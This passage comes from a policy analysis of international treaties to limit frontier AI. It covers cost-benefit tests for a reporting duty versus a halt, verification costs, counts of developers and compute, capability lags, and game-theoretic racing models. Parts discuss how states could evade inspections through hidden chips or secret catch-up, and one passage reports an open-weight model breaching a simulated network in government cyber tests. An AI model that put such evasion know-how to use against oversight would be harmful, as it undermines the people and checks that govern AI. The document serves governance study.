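But that $670 billion is not itself the loss. If companies stop building, the country keeps the money and the engineers, and loses only what the investment would have returned above its cost. (Adding the fall in technology shares would count the same lost profits twice.)

One way to estimate F for a halt is to add up the output lost to slower growth. Suppose new frontier models would have added one percentage point a year to American growth. With a halt, output is 1% lower in the first year, 2% lower in the second, and so on up to 10% in the tenth. The ten-year loss adds up to 55% of a year's GDP, or $17 trillion. If AI would instead have raised growth from 2% to 10%, the loss is $197 trillion. Both figures are too low because they leave out the years after the tenth, when output would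 still be lower.

F is much smaller for a reporting duty. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million. If the loss is proportional to the delay, delaying ten gigawatts of new capacity by a week each year would cost about $1 billion a year, but a reporting duty need not delay anything.

Dollar estimates also don't reflect how quickly extra income loses its value. In a later talk, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. Under one standard assumption about how people value extra consumption, the answer is 33%. If they are more averse to risk, it falls to 2% or less, because a fourth television adds little to an already comfortable life. It rises again to about 25% if AI also halves mortality, since people then weigh the risk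 of dying from AI against the risk of dying from diseases such as cancer. Medicine may therefore be the largest part of F, and a treaty that halts AI development could preserve that part by exempting narrow medical systems.

Governments may also weigh the prospect of beating a rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the value of a safe victory at 1 and allow the harm from losing control to be greater than that. They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15% and conclude that a moratorium serves a state's own interest if the harm is large enough. In the simplest case, where racing guarantees victory unless it ends in disaster and pausing is worth nothing, the harm must be at least about 5.7 times the value of winning (0.85 divided by 0.15). Extinction surely meets that threshold, but a leader who imagines the catastrophe as a bad industrial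 accident might not think it does.

### Verification, secrets and negotiation

No AI inspectorate exists, so V has to be estimated from its parts. Staff would be expensive by the standards of arms control. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). A thousand specialists at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, which is several times what the IAEA spends on safeguards but about 0.15% of the $670 billion in AI investment.

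Equipment could cost far more. If monitoring devices added 5% to a hardware bill of $670 billion, they would cost about $34 billion a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other layers are nearly ready, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie.

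Estimates differ on how soon the equipment could be ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at once, but that most other methods need years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on data centres within a few years. Supporters of Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China set out in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* and described in *Introducing Plan A*, give the shortest estimate, one to two years.

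Verification costs also affect whether a deal can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so after two years it would need only 5.7 months, and inspectors would have to find cheating faster. In the paper's invented units, each country gains 1.5 from the pause before paying for monitoring. The monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country 0.86 at the start and 1.80 by month 24, and the deal stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. At half the monitoring cost, the deal lasts until month 31.8, and at double the cost it never starts. Nobody has measured the real cost, so these dates show only how sensitive the result is to it.

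Gan's model leaves out S, which blocked many earlier agreements and is hard to estimate for AI. Inspectors could see training methods, customers' data or military work, and someone who copied a model's parameters would have the product itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspectors to randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust, though they call building one "a tall order". A halt would also make some secrets less valuable, since a stolen training method is of little use to a country that follows the rules.

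Negotiators' salaries are a small part of A. Most of it is what a government concedes to get the talks started, plus the attention its officials could have given to domestic rules.

### A reporting duty and a halt

In the table, F for the halt assumes one extra percentage point of growth. V for the halt comes from the staff and equipment figures, and V for the reporting duty is a budget slightly larger than what the IAEA spends on safeguards. S for the halt is a one-in-ten chance of a leak that costs $1 trillion. The values of q and A are guesses, as is S for the reporting duty.

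| Term, over ten years | Reporting duty | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits forgone, F | $10 billion | $17 trillion |
| Verification, V | $2 billion | $350 billion |
| Exposed secrets, S | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Negotiation, A | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Chance that it is adopted and holds, q | 50% | 5% |
| A/q | $200 million | $20 billion |
| Break-even, d* | 0.0005 percentage points | 0.51 percentage points |

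To pass the test, the reporting duty has to lower the risk by only one chance in 200,000, but it can't lower the risk at all unless someone reads the reports and has the power to act on them. Otherwise d, the reduction in risk, is zero, and the duty fails the test even if it costs very little.

The halt is worth its cost only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.51 percentage points (d*), or about one chance in 200. F accounts for 97% of that cost. If the total risk is 1% and policy can remove half of it, as in Jones's baseline, the halt lowers the risk by 0.5 points (d) and narrowly fails. If the risk is 5% and policy can again remove half, d is 2.5 points and the halt passes comfortably. But if AI would also have raised growth to 10% a year, d* is 5.8 points and the halt fails.

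Estimates of F and d should rise and fall together. AI that multiplied economic growth by five would probably also be more dangerous than AI that added one point, so anyone who assumes huge benefits and a tiny risk, or the reverse, should explain why. The AI Futures Project assumes that both the benefits and the risk are large. In a worked example that Gan uses, unrestricted development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. That risk falls to 40% under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. A fall of 35 percentage points would justify even the most expensive halt above, though both percentages are judgements.

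The cost of a halt grows faster than its length, because the lost growth compounds. With one extra point of growth a year, a twenty-year halt costs $65 trillion in forgone output, nearly four times as much as a ten-year one, and d* rises to 1.9 points. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) contemplate a halt that might last decades. They accept that it would mean forgoing useful capabilities, giving up America's lead and hurting industry and financial markets, but argue that racing is worse.

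A halt can also postpone a catastrophe without preventing it. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, d may be small or even negative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models such a pause while chips keep accumulating. Waiting prolongs exposure to existing systems, but the developer restarts with more computing power and so spends less time in the later, dangerous stages. With the model's illustrative numbers, these effects cancel if the pause begins at month 12.8, and a later pause raises the risk. The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on how people use the time.

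### What carries over from nuclear and biological weapons

Arms control supplies good evidence for some of the terms and almost none for F.

| Term | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Small: states could give up the bomb and keep power stations | Small for a weapons ban, larger if inspections slow medicine | Large: the restricted models are also the commercial product |
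| V | Low for large plants that make scarce material | High: ordinary laboratories, and stocks that regrow | Low for large training sites, high for copies of a finished model |
| S | Mostly military, such as the location of targets | Biodefence work and companies' trade secrets | Both kinds, and a thief can copy the product itself |
| d | Lasts while bomb material stays hard to make | Doubtful without inspections | Shrinks as better algorithms reduce the chips required |
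| A and q | Slow but successful for inspections of civilian plants | Six years of talks on inspections failed | Unknown, and rules may need frequent revision |

The visible sites are the best argument for treating AI like nuclear technology, and War on the Rocks rates the monitoring of training compute as moderately transparent. After training, the comparison with biology fits better. An inspector can detect missing uranium by weighing the stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place. V is therefore much lower before a dangerous model exists than after, which is a reason to agree on limits early, even though evidence about d is weakest then.

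Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that because AI chips have mixed uses, AI inspectors also face a harder question than chemical inspectors, who can check whether a substance is present. AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and two governments can disagree about that in good faith.

A set of rules for AI would also go out of date sooner than the nuclear record suggests. States agreed on the IAEA's model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency was founded, and that text still underlies safeguards. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Scher and colleagues cite a trend of the computing power needed for a given capability falling to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after five years a developer would need less than half a per cent of the original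 amount. Their draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms, which raises F again.

### The test for one more developer

The same reasoning shows whether a treaty should bind an additional developer. Let Δ stand for the change that binding it would cause. If the developer's inclusion doesn't affect q and adds nothing to the cost of the talks, bind it when

Δd·L > ΔF + ΔV + ΔS

Suppose the reporting duty costs a small developer and its inspectors $5 million over ten years. Binding that developer is worthwhile if doing so lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 1.5 in a billion. If a halt makes the same developer give up $50 billion in benefits, binding it must lower that probability by more than about 1.5 in 100,000. A treaty can therefore sensibly require reports from many developers and stop only a few.

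Often, though, the developer's inclusion does affect q, because its home government has to agree. Take a halt that lowers the risk by two points, so that it is worth about $50 trillion if it holds, and suppose it has a 10% chance. If bringing in another country reduces that chance to 9%, the treaty's expected value falls by a tenth. To make up for it, the new member has to remove another 0.16 points of risk. For a country with one minor laboratory that is a lot to ask, but for the home of a leading developer it may be very little. (Δd also depends on who else is bound, so the developer that brings the least benefit when it joins first may matter most when it is the last one outside.)

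### Objections

The probabilities are guesses, but this matters less for the reporting duty, because its break-even is so low that estimates of d a thousand times apart can both pass. A bigger problem is that with L at $3,400 trillion, almost any cheap measure passes, including useless ones whose supporters imagine a small benefit. The calculation is therefore bad at choosing between cheap measures, and someone still has to explain how each one would prevent a catastrophe. For a halt, the guesses determine whether it passes. Governments could at least publish their estimates, so that critics would know whether they disagree about the danger or about the economy.

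A second worry is that a treaty rewards cheats, and Gan's model partly supports it. The monitoring that deters a secret advance at the start of the pause catches only 32% of attempts in time. It deters because an attempt isn't worthwhile on average, but a government that tries anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% takes six times as much monitoring, at a cost of 5.2 units, while each country gains only 1.5 units from the pause.

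Experience with nuclear weapons is more encouraging. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted, though weaker predecessors missed some. This record would not include a perfectly hidden violation. AI inspectors would also start with some chips unaccounted for. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 150,000 of every ten million chips missing, five times as many as needed to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a little over three months.

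The formula omits the possibility that a treaty takes effect and then collapses. If that has probability r and costs the state B, the numerator of d* gains the term rB/q. For the halt, if collapse is as likely as success and would cost $20 trillion in lost growth and a lost lead, the break-even doubles to 1.1 points. Accounting for cheating this way seems better than dismissing it or treating it as a decisive objection.

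Verification might also concentrate power. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, and would put a council led by the United States and China in charge. They reply that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but otherwise the surveillance powers are the more immediate danger, and governments don't always give such powers back. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to very large amounts of computing power and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Any remaining risk reduces d. If a halt raised the chance of a lasting dictatorship by half a point, and that were half as bad as the catastrophe, d would fall by a quarter of a point.

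Finally, a low q is often treated as decisive, but it rules out an agreement only when governments pay heavily in advance, because q multiplies the costs inside the bracket as well as the benefits. Scher and colleagues themselves say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Yet a halt that lowers the risk by two points has an expected value of about $2.5 trillion at a 5% chance of success, and still about $500 billion at 1%. If Washington made concessions worth $1 trillion just to open talks that had a 1% chance, A/q would be $100 trillion and d* would rise to about 3.5 points.

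A state can therefore spend modestly at first on raising q or lowering V, and make its concessions conditional on the treaty taking effect. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. Even if no treaty follows, a government could use much of the verification equipment to check developers at home.

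## How many developers there are, and what leaving some out costs

The benefit of binding one more developer depends on who would still be outside the treaty, so negotiators need a list of developers the treaty might bind. The length of that list depends on where they count.

| Level | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| States with frontier developers | 2 | The United States, with China some months behind |
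| Frontier developers | Roughly 11 to 16 | Five to ten American, about six Chinese |
| Organisations with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, mid-2025 | At least 12 | Seven American, three Chinese, one French, one Saudi |
| Largest owners of AI compute, end of 2025 | 5, with 71% of the total | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Makers of advanced AI chips | 5 | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei |

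There is a case for changing the first number to one. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. But China is close enough behind that a treaty without it would not stay effective for long.

The number of frontier developers depends on how strictly one defines the frontier. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who would regulate companies rather than models, put the number in the United States at five to ten. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to six leading AI firms in China, though a firm can lead in China without being at the frontier. The US government's published evaluations in 2026 focused on three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot. A strict list might include only those three from China, and a looser one would add Mistral in France.

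Counting organisations with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP gives a poor list of frontier developers, although it looks more objective. Epoch AI searched new releases, leaderboards and popular downloads, and by mid-2025 had found 33 such models from twelve organisations. The twelve include Inflection and the oil company Saudi Aramco, which few people would call frontier developers, but not DeepSeek, whose R1 model took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Scher and colleagues. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch inferred the compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models of known size. Twelve is a minimum, because Epoch couldn't rule out that another 22 models were above the threshold, and other developers may have passed it since.

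Much of the appeal of regulating chips is that only a few companies own or make most of them. Epoch AI finds that the five largest owners raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the chips that the four American makers design. A treaty that controlled chip production would therefore need Taiwan's cooperation, although Taiwan has no developer near the frontier.

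### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories get to use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five American developers had available for research, training and running models. The evidence in the last column comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

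| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts of power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip fleet and a rough estimate of the laboratory's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo to investors that put it at 1.4 gigawatts |
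| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip purchases, about half of them for the laboratory |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centres in Memphis |

The OpenAI estimate is the most solid. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. It divides the reported power by what each type of chip and its server draw, then converts the result into an equivalent number of H100s. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion, by market rental prices and gets 1.64 million.

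The DeepMind figure involves more guesswork. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, and its finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute serves cloud customers. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. Both assumed percentages could be far off, so the interval runs from 1 million to 2.5 million.

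The five estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, but customers take time to install them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. That puts the five developers' share at 38% or 51%, and OpenAI's at 11% or 15%. (The 51% is slightly too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta.) Epoch's conclusion that the five probably used less than half looks right, but the margin may be narrow.

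So a treaty that bound only these five developers would have left about ten million H100-equivalents in other hands. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 30,000 chips, that is enough in principle for more than 300 such runs at once. Most of those chips were doing other work, such as selecting the posts and advertisements people see, and their owners had no plans to train a frontier model. But a lease can quickly change how chips are used. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre xAI built for its own models, and part of Colossus 2, for $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 280,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

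If the treaty also bound the owners of compute, it would reach OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies they rent from. Binding only the five largest owners would not be enough, because neither SpaceX nor CoreWeave is among them.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only five American developers so far, partly because Epoch's researchers know the American industry better. They believe that no Chinese developer had as much compute as these five. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind, so a treaty that chose which developers to bind by compute alone could leave out the developer most likely to catch up.

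### How far behind the followers are

A developer's lag is the time it needs to reach the leader's current capability. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they estimate how long ago the leader was at the developer's current level.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compares models with a method that examiners use to compare students. It gives each model an ability score θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). Fitting these scores to thousands of results puts every model on one scale, even if some were not tested on every question. On CAISI's published scale, 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the best American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. American models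 had reached DeepSeek's level about eight months earlier.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the same model looked only about two months behind. CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private, which makes its figure more believable, although as an American agency it has an interest in the answer.

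CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a later Chinese model with American ones by release date. The UK's AI Security Institute has published a comparison of the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*.

| Comparison | Source | Skills tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | General | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
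| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, spring 2026 | CAISI | General | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 behind American models, June 2026 | CAISI | General | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 behind American models, June 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| Open-weight behind closed models, since January 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 |
| Open-weight behind closed models, mid-2026 | UK institute, in Clark | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight behind closed models, October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

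Most of these figures fall between four and eight months, but headlines have varied much more. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind in hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average. A developer can be level in one skill and half a year behind in another, and hacking is presumably more relevant to a treaty than front-end coding.

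Percentage gaps are even less reliable. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives an analyst's estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3% in October, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench test. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* quoted a different index, on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28%. The difference between the two estimates reflects the tests more than any change in the models over those two months. When both models get most questions right, a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score.

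The lag may still be growing. Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months, because American rules now restrict the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad and American developers are making their models harder to "distil". Distilling means training a new model on the answers of a better one, and several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to it. The forecast lag would still be within the range that Epoch has recorded since 2023.

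All these figures compare models the public can use. If American developers hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese developers do, the true lag is longer.

### How long a partial halt would last

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would catch up in "a couple of years". The only source they cite for either estimate is a 2025 chart comparing countries' AI models, made by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Later measurements support the six-month estimate well, but there is much less evidence for the estimate of a couple of years.

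Treating the lag as the time bought assumes that the outsider carries on at the leaders' old pace. Let G be the gap between the frozen frontier and the best outsider, v the outsider's speed, and u the speed at which the leaders would have advanced without the treaty. The outsider catches up after G/v. But governments care about when someone builds a dangerous system, and that system may be more capable than anything that exists when the halt begins. If it lies a distance X above the frontier, the treaty delays it by

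(G + X)/v − X/u

Epoch AI estimates that the best closed models in 2026 lead the best open-weight models by an average of 8 points on its index, and that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so 8 points is a reasonable value of G for a halt that binds only American developers. At 14 points a year, an outsider would need about seven months to close the gap. Epoch's measured lag for the same models is four months, perhaps because the frontier moved faster than usual this year. An outsider would have to close the gap at its own speed, so seven months is the safer estimate unless the outsider has also sped up.

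Suppose the dangerous system is 14 points above today's frontier, where the leaders would have arrived in a year.

| Outsider's speed, points a year | Months until it matches the frozen frontier | Months by which the dangerous system is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13.7 | 25.7 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| 14 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 18 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 22 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 28 | 3.4 | −2.6 |

If the outsider keeps the leaders' old pace, the treaty delays the dangerous system by exactly the outsider's lag, however far away the danger is. If the outsider slows to half that pace, the delay is more than two years. If it speeds up by 57%, to 22 points a year, there is no delay. Beyond that, the dangerous system arrives earlier than it would have without a treaty, from a developer that no one is inspecting. The further away the danger is, the less acceleration it takes to cancel out the delay, and for a system two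 years away, 29% is enough. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far away superintelligence is, so they can't say how much acceleration would cancel out their six months.

Outsiders could speed up by taking on chips, staff or customers that the leaders no longer need or can no longer keep. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. If the other four developers used the same share, a halt would idle about three million H100-equivalents, and their owners would want to lease them to someone else. One per cent of those chips would be enough for the 10²⁶ FLOP run described above. American law could forbid such leases, but it would have to cover the chips' owners as well as the developers.

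It is harder to keep people from leaving. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so even a few hundred of them moving abroad could matter. Customers would probably leave last, since the bound developers could still sell their existing models and a developer outside the treaty would have nothing better to offer until it caught up. After that, the shift could be large. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading firms earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so if a tenth of that revenue moved to them, their own AI revenue would roughly double.

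An outsider might also slow down. If distillation explains much of China's progress, Chinese developers can copy the frozen American models until they catch up, but then they would have nobody to copy and the delay would grow. Restrictions on chip rental would have the same effect. Reuters reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that Z.ai had already postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The pace of 14 points a year could therefore be too high or too low, and which of the two it is matters more than whether the lag is six months or eight.

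If China also joins the treaty, the most capable developer outside it is probably in Europe or the Gulf. Epoch's mid-2025 list allows a rough check on the "couple of years" estimate. The largest training run listed, for xAI's Grok-3, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, someone could match Grok-3 two years later with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two and a half times what Mistral used for Mistral Large 2. So two years looks about right, though the trend could slow if most of the world's AI researchers stopped working on better algorithms.

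But a third-country developer with enough chips could continue training an open-weight model instead of starting from its own last model. Those that Chinese companies published before the treaty would still be available, and the best of them trail the frontier by months. It's unclear how far a developer could get this way without the original team's data and experience, so two years is better treated as an upper estimate for a US–China halt that nobody enforces elsewhere.

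### Concentration and spread

AI compute is becoming concentrated in the top two developers. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute was quadrupling each year while the world's tripled. In Epoch's illustration, if the two developers start with 20% and keep growing a third faster than the world total, their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Consistent with this trend, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

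If only the largest training runs are dangerous, this trend reduces the number of developers a treaty has to bind. In a few years, it might have to bind only two or three, all under American law.

Developers outside the top two can still gain compute while their share of it shrinks. In Epoch's illustration, the world total triples every year, so it is 243 times as large after five years. The other developers' share falls from 80% to 20%, but 20% of the new total is about 60 times what they had at the start. Epoch doubts that such growth can continue for that long without an economic transformation. Even with much slower growth, developers outside the top two would have more compute than today, and concentration would not stop them from reaching today's frontier.

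Cheaper training makes this easier. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, the 30,000 chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run cost about $940 million. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, after three years about 1,100 chips would be enough, at a cost of $35 million. Hundreds of companies and most governments could afford that. The number of models shows that development has already spread. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index, credits the United States with 50 models and China with 30. That is far more models than a dozen developers would need to stay at the frontier.

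So a treaty that tries to stop the next and larger systems can start with a handful of companies in two countries. If it also has to keep everyone else from reaching the level those companies have now, the list grows every year. A fixed limit on training compute would have to fall to keep up, and each reduction would bring in smaller developers. (How many models would cross a given limit is a separate forecast.)

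Open-weight models change the count in a different way, because people can use them without involving a developer. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 broke through an entire simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Moonshot had scheduled the release of K3's weights for a few days after the test results came out. For dangers that come from using a model of this kind, the count includes everyone with a suitable server. No treaty can bind all of them, so it has to bind the few developers able to build the next such model before they publish it. At the lags in the table above, an open-weight developer outside the treaty would match a newly released closed model within four to eight months, which leaves very little time to negotiate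 with that developer.

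## How the number of developers changes the incentives to race, join and comply

As the number of frontier developers grows, a treaty becomes more necessary and harder to achieve. It becomes more necessary partly because each additional developer adds to the risk of a catastrophe. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten developers at 2% each, that chance is 18.3%. Binding five of them to rules that remove their risk lowers it to 9.6%, and binding eight lowers it to 4.0%.

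At these values, each developer that joins lowers the risk by roughly two percentage points, regardless of who else has joined. Binding half the developers gives about half the safety benefit, so negotiators can start with whichever developers are willing to join. This does not hold when p is large.

| Developers left unbound, out of ten | Total risk at p = 2% | At p = 50% | At p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
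| 10 | 18.3% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 96.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 50% | 95% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column describes a system that almost no developer could build without losing control of it. In that case, binding nine of the ten developers only delays the danger until the tenth builds the system, and nearly all the lasting protection comes from binding the last developer. Much of the disagreement about partial treaties probably comes from different estimates of p.

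The formula assumes that developers fail independently, which they wouldn't. They use similar methods, hire from the same pool of people and copy one another's results. In the extreme case, they all share a technique that is either safe or disastrous for everyone. The total risk from ten developers is then 2%, and binding nine of them doesn't reduce it. Correlation therefore lowers the total risk but makes the last unbound developer matter more. The formula also assumes that the rules work perfectly. If failures are independent but the rules only halve each developer's risk, binding all ten leaves a total risk of 9.6%, the same as binding five to perfect rules.

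### Racing

The risk per developer also depends on how many developers there are, because a developer that expects to lose may take fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

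A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is 1, a team can make up for the largest possible gap in skill by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than watching a rival win. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when the two effects balance, at

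s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ and e both at 1, it is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous.

Enmity and the number of teams appear in this formula only as a product, so halving the enmity between ten teams does as much good as removing five of them. This matters because treaties usually can't remove developers.

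Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when e is 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everybody's | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
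| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 5 | 3% | 1% | 17% |
| Everybody's | 5 | 10% | 22% | 38% |

When all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much risk as it must to stay ahead of the second team. The average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so the leader has less room for caution when there are more teams.

The fifth row contains the one narrow exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones, which don't need to. If skill matters a lot, going from two teams to five lowers the risk because a weak team is less likely to win. But the skill a team needs to feel safe taking full precautions also rises with the number of rivals, and with ten teams the risk is higher than with two.

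The result that ignorance is always safest is more awkward for treaty designers, because the purpose of verification is to give rivals information about each other. But that result depends on the strong assumption that teams choose their safety level once and can't react to what they see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm that can hide its internal progress until deployment can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. A treaty with inspectors looks much more like this model than the first.

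It also shows that racing isn't inevitable. Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the firm in front pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, even though each firm cares only about its own profits. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

Firms profit more from joint pacing than from joint racing once the annual risk of disaster exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed, and α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. If profits would grow by 30% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the break-even risk is 15% a year. This threshold is so high because the firms count only their lost profits. A government that also counts its citizens' lives should want to slow down at a much lower risk.

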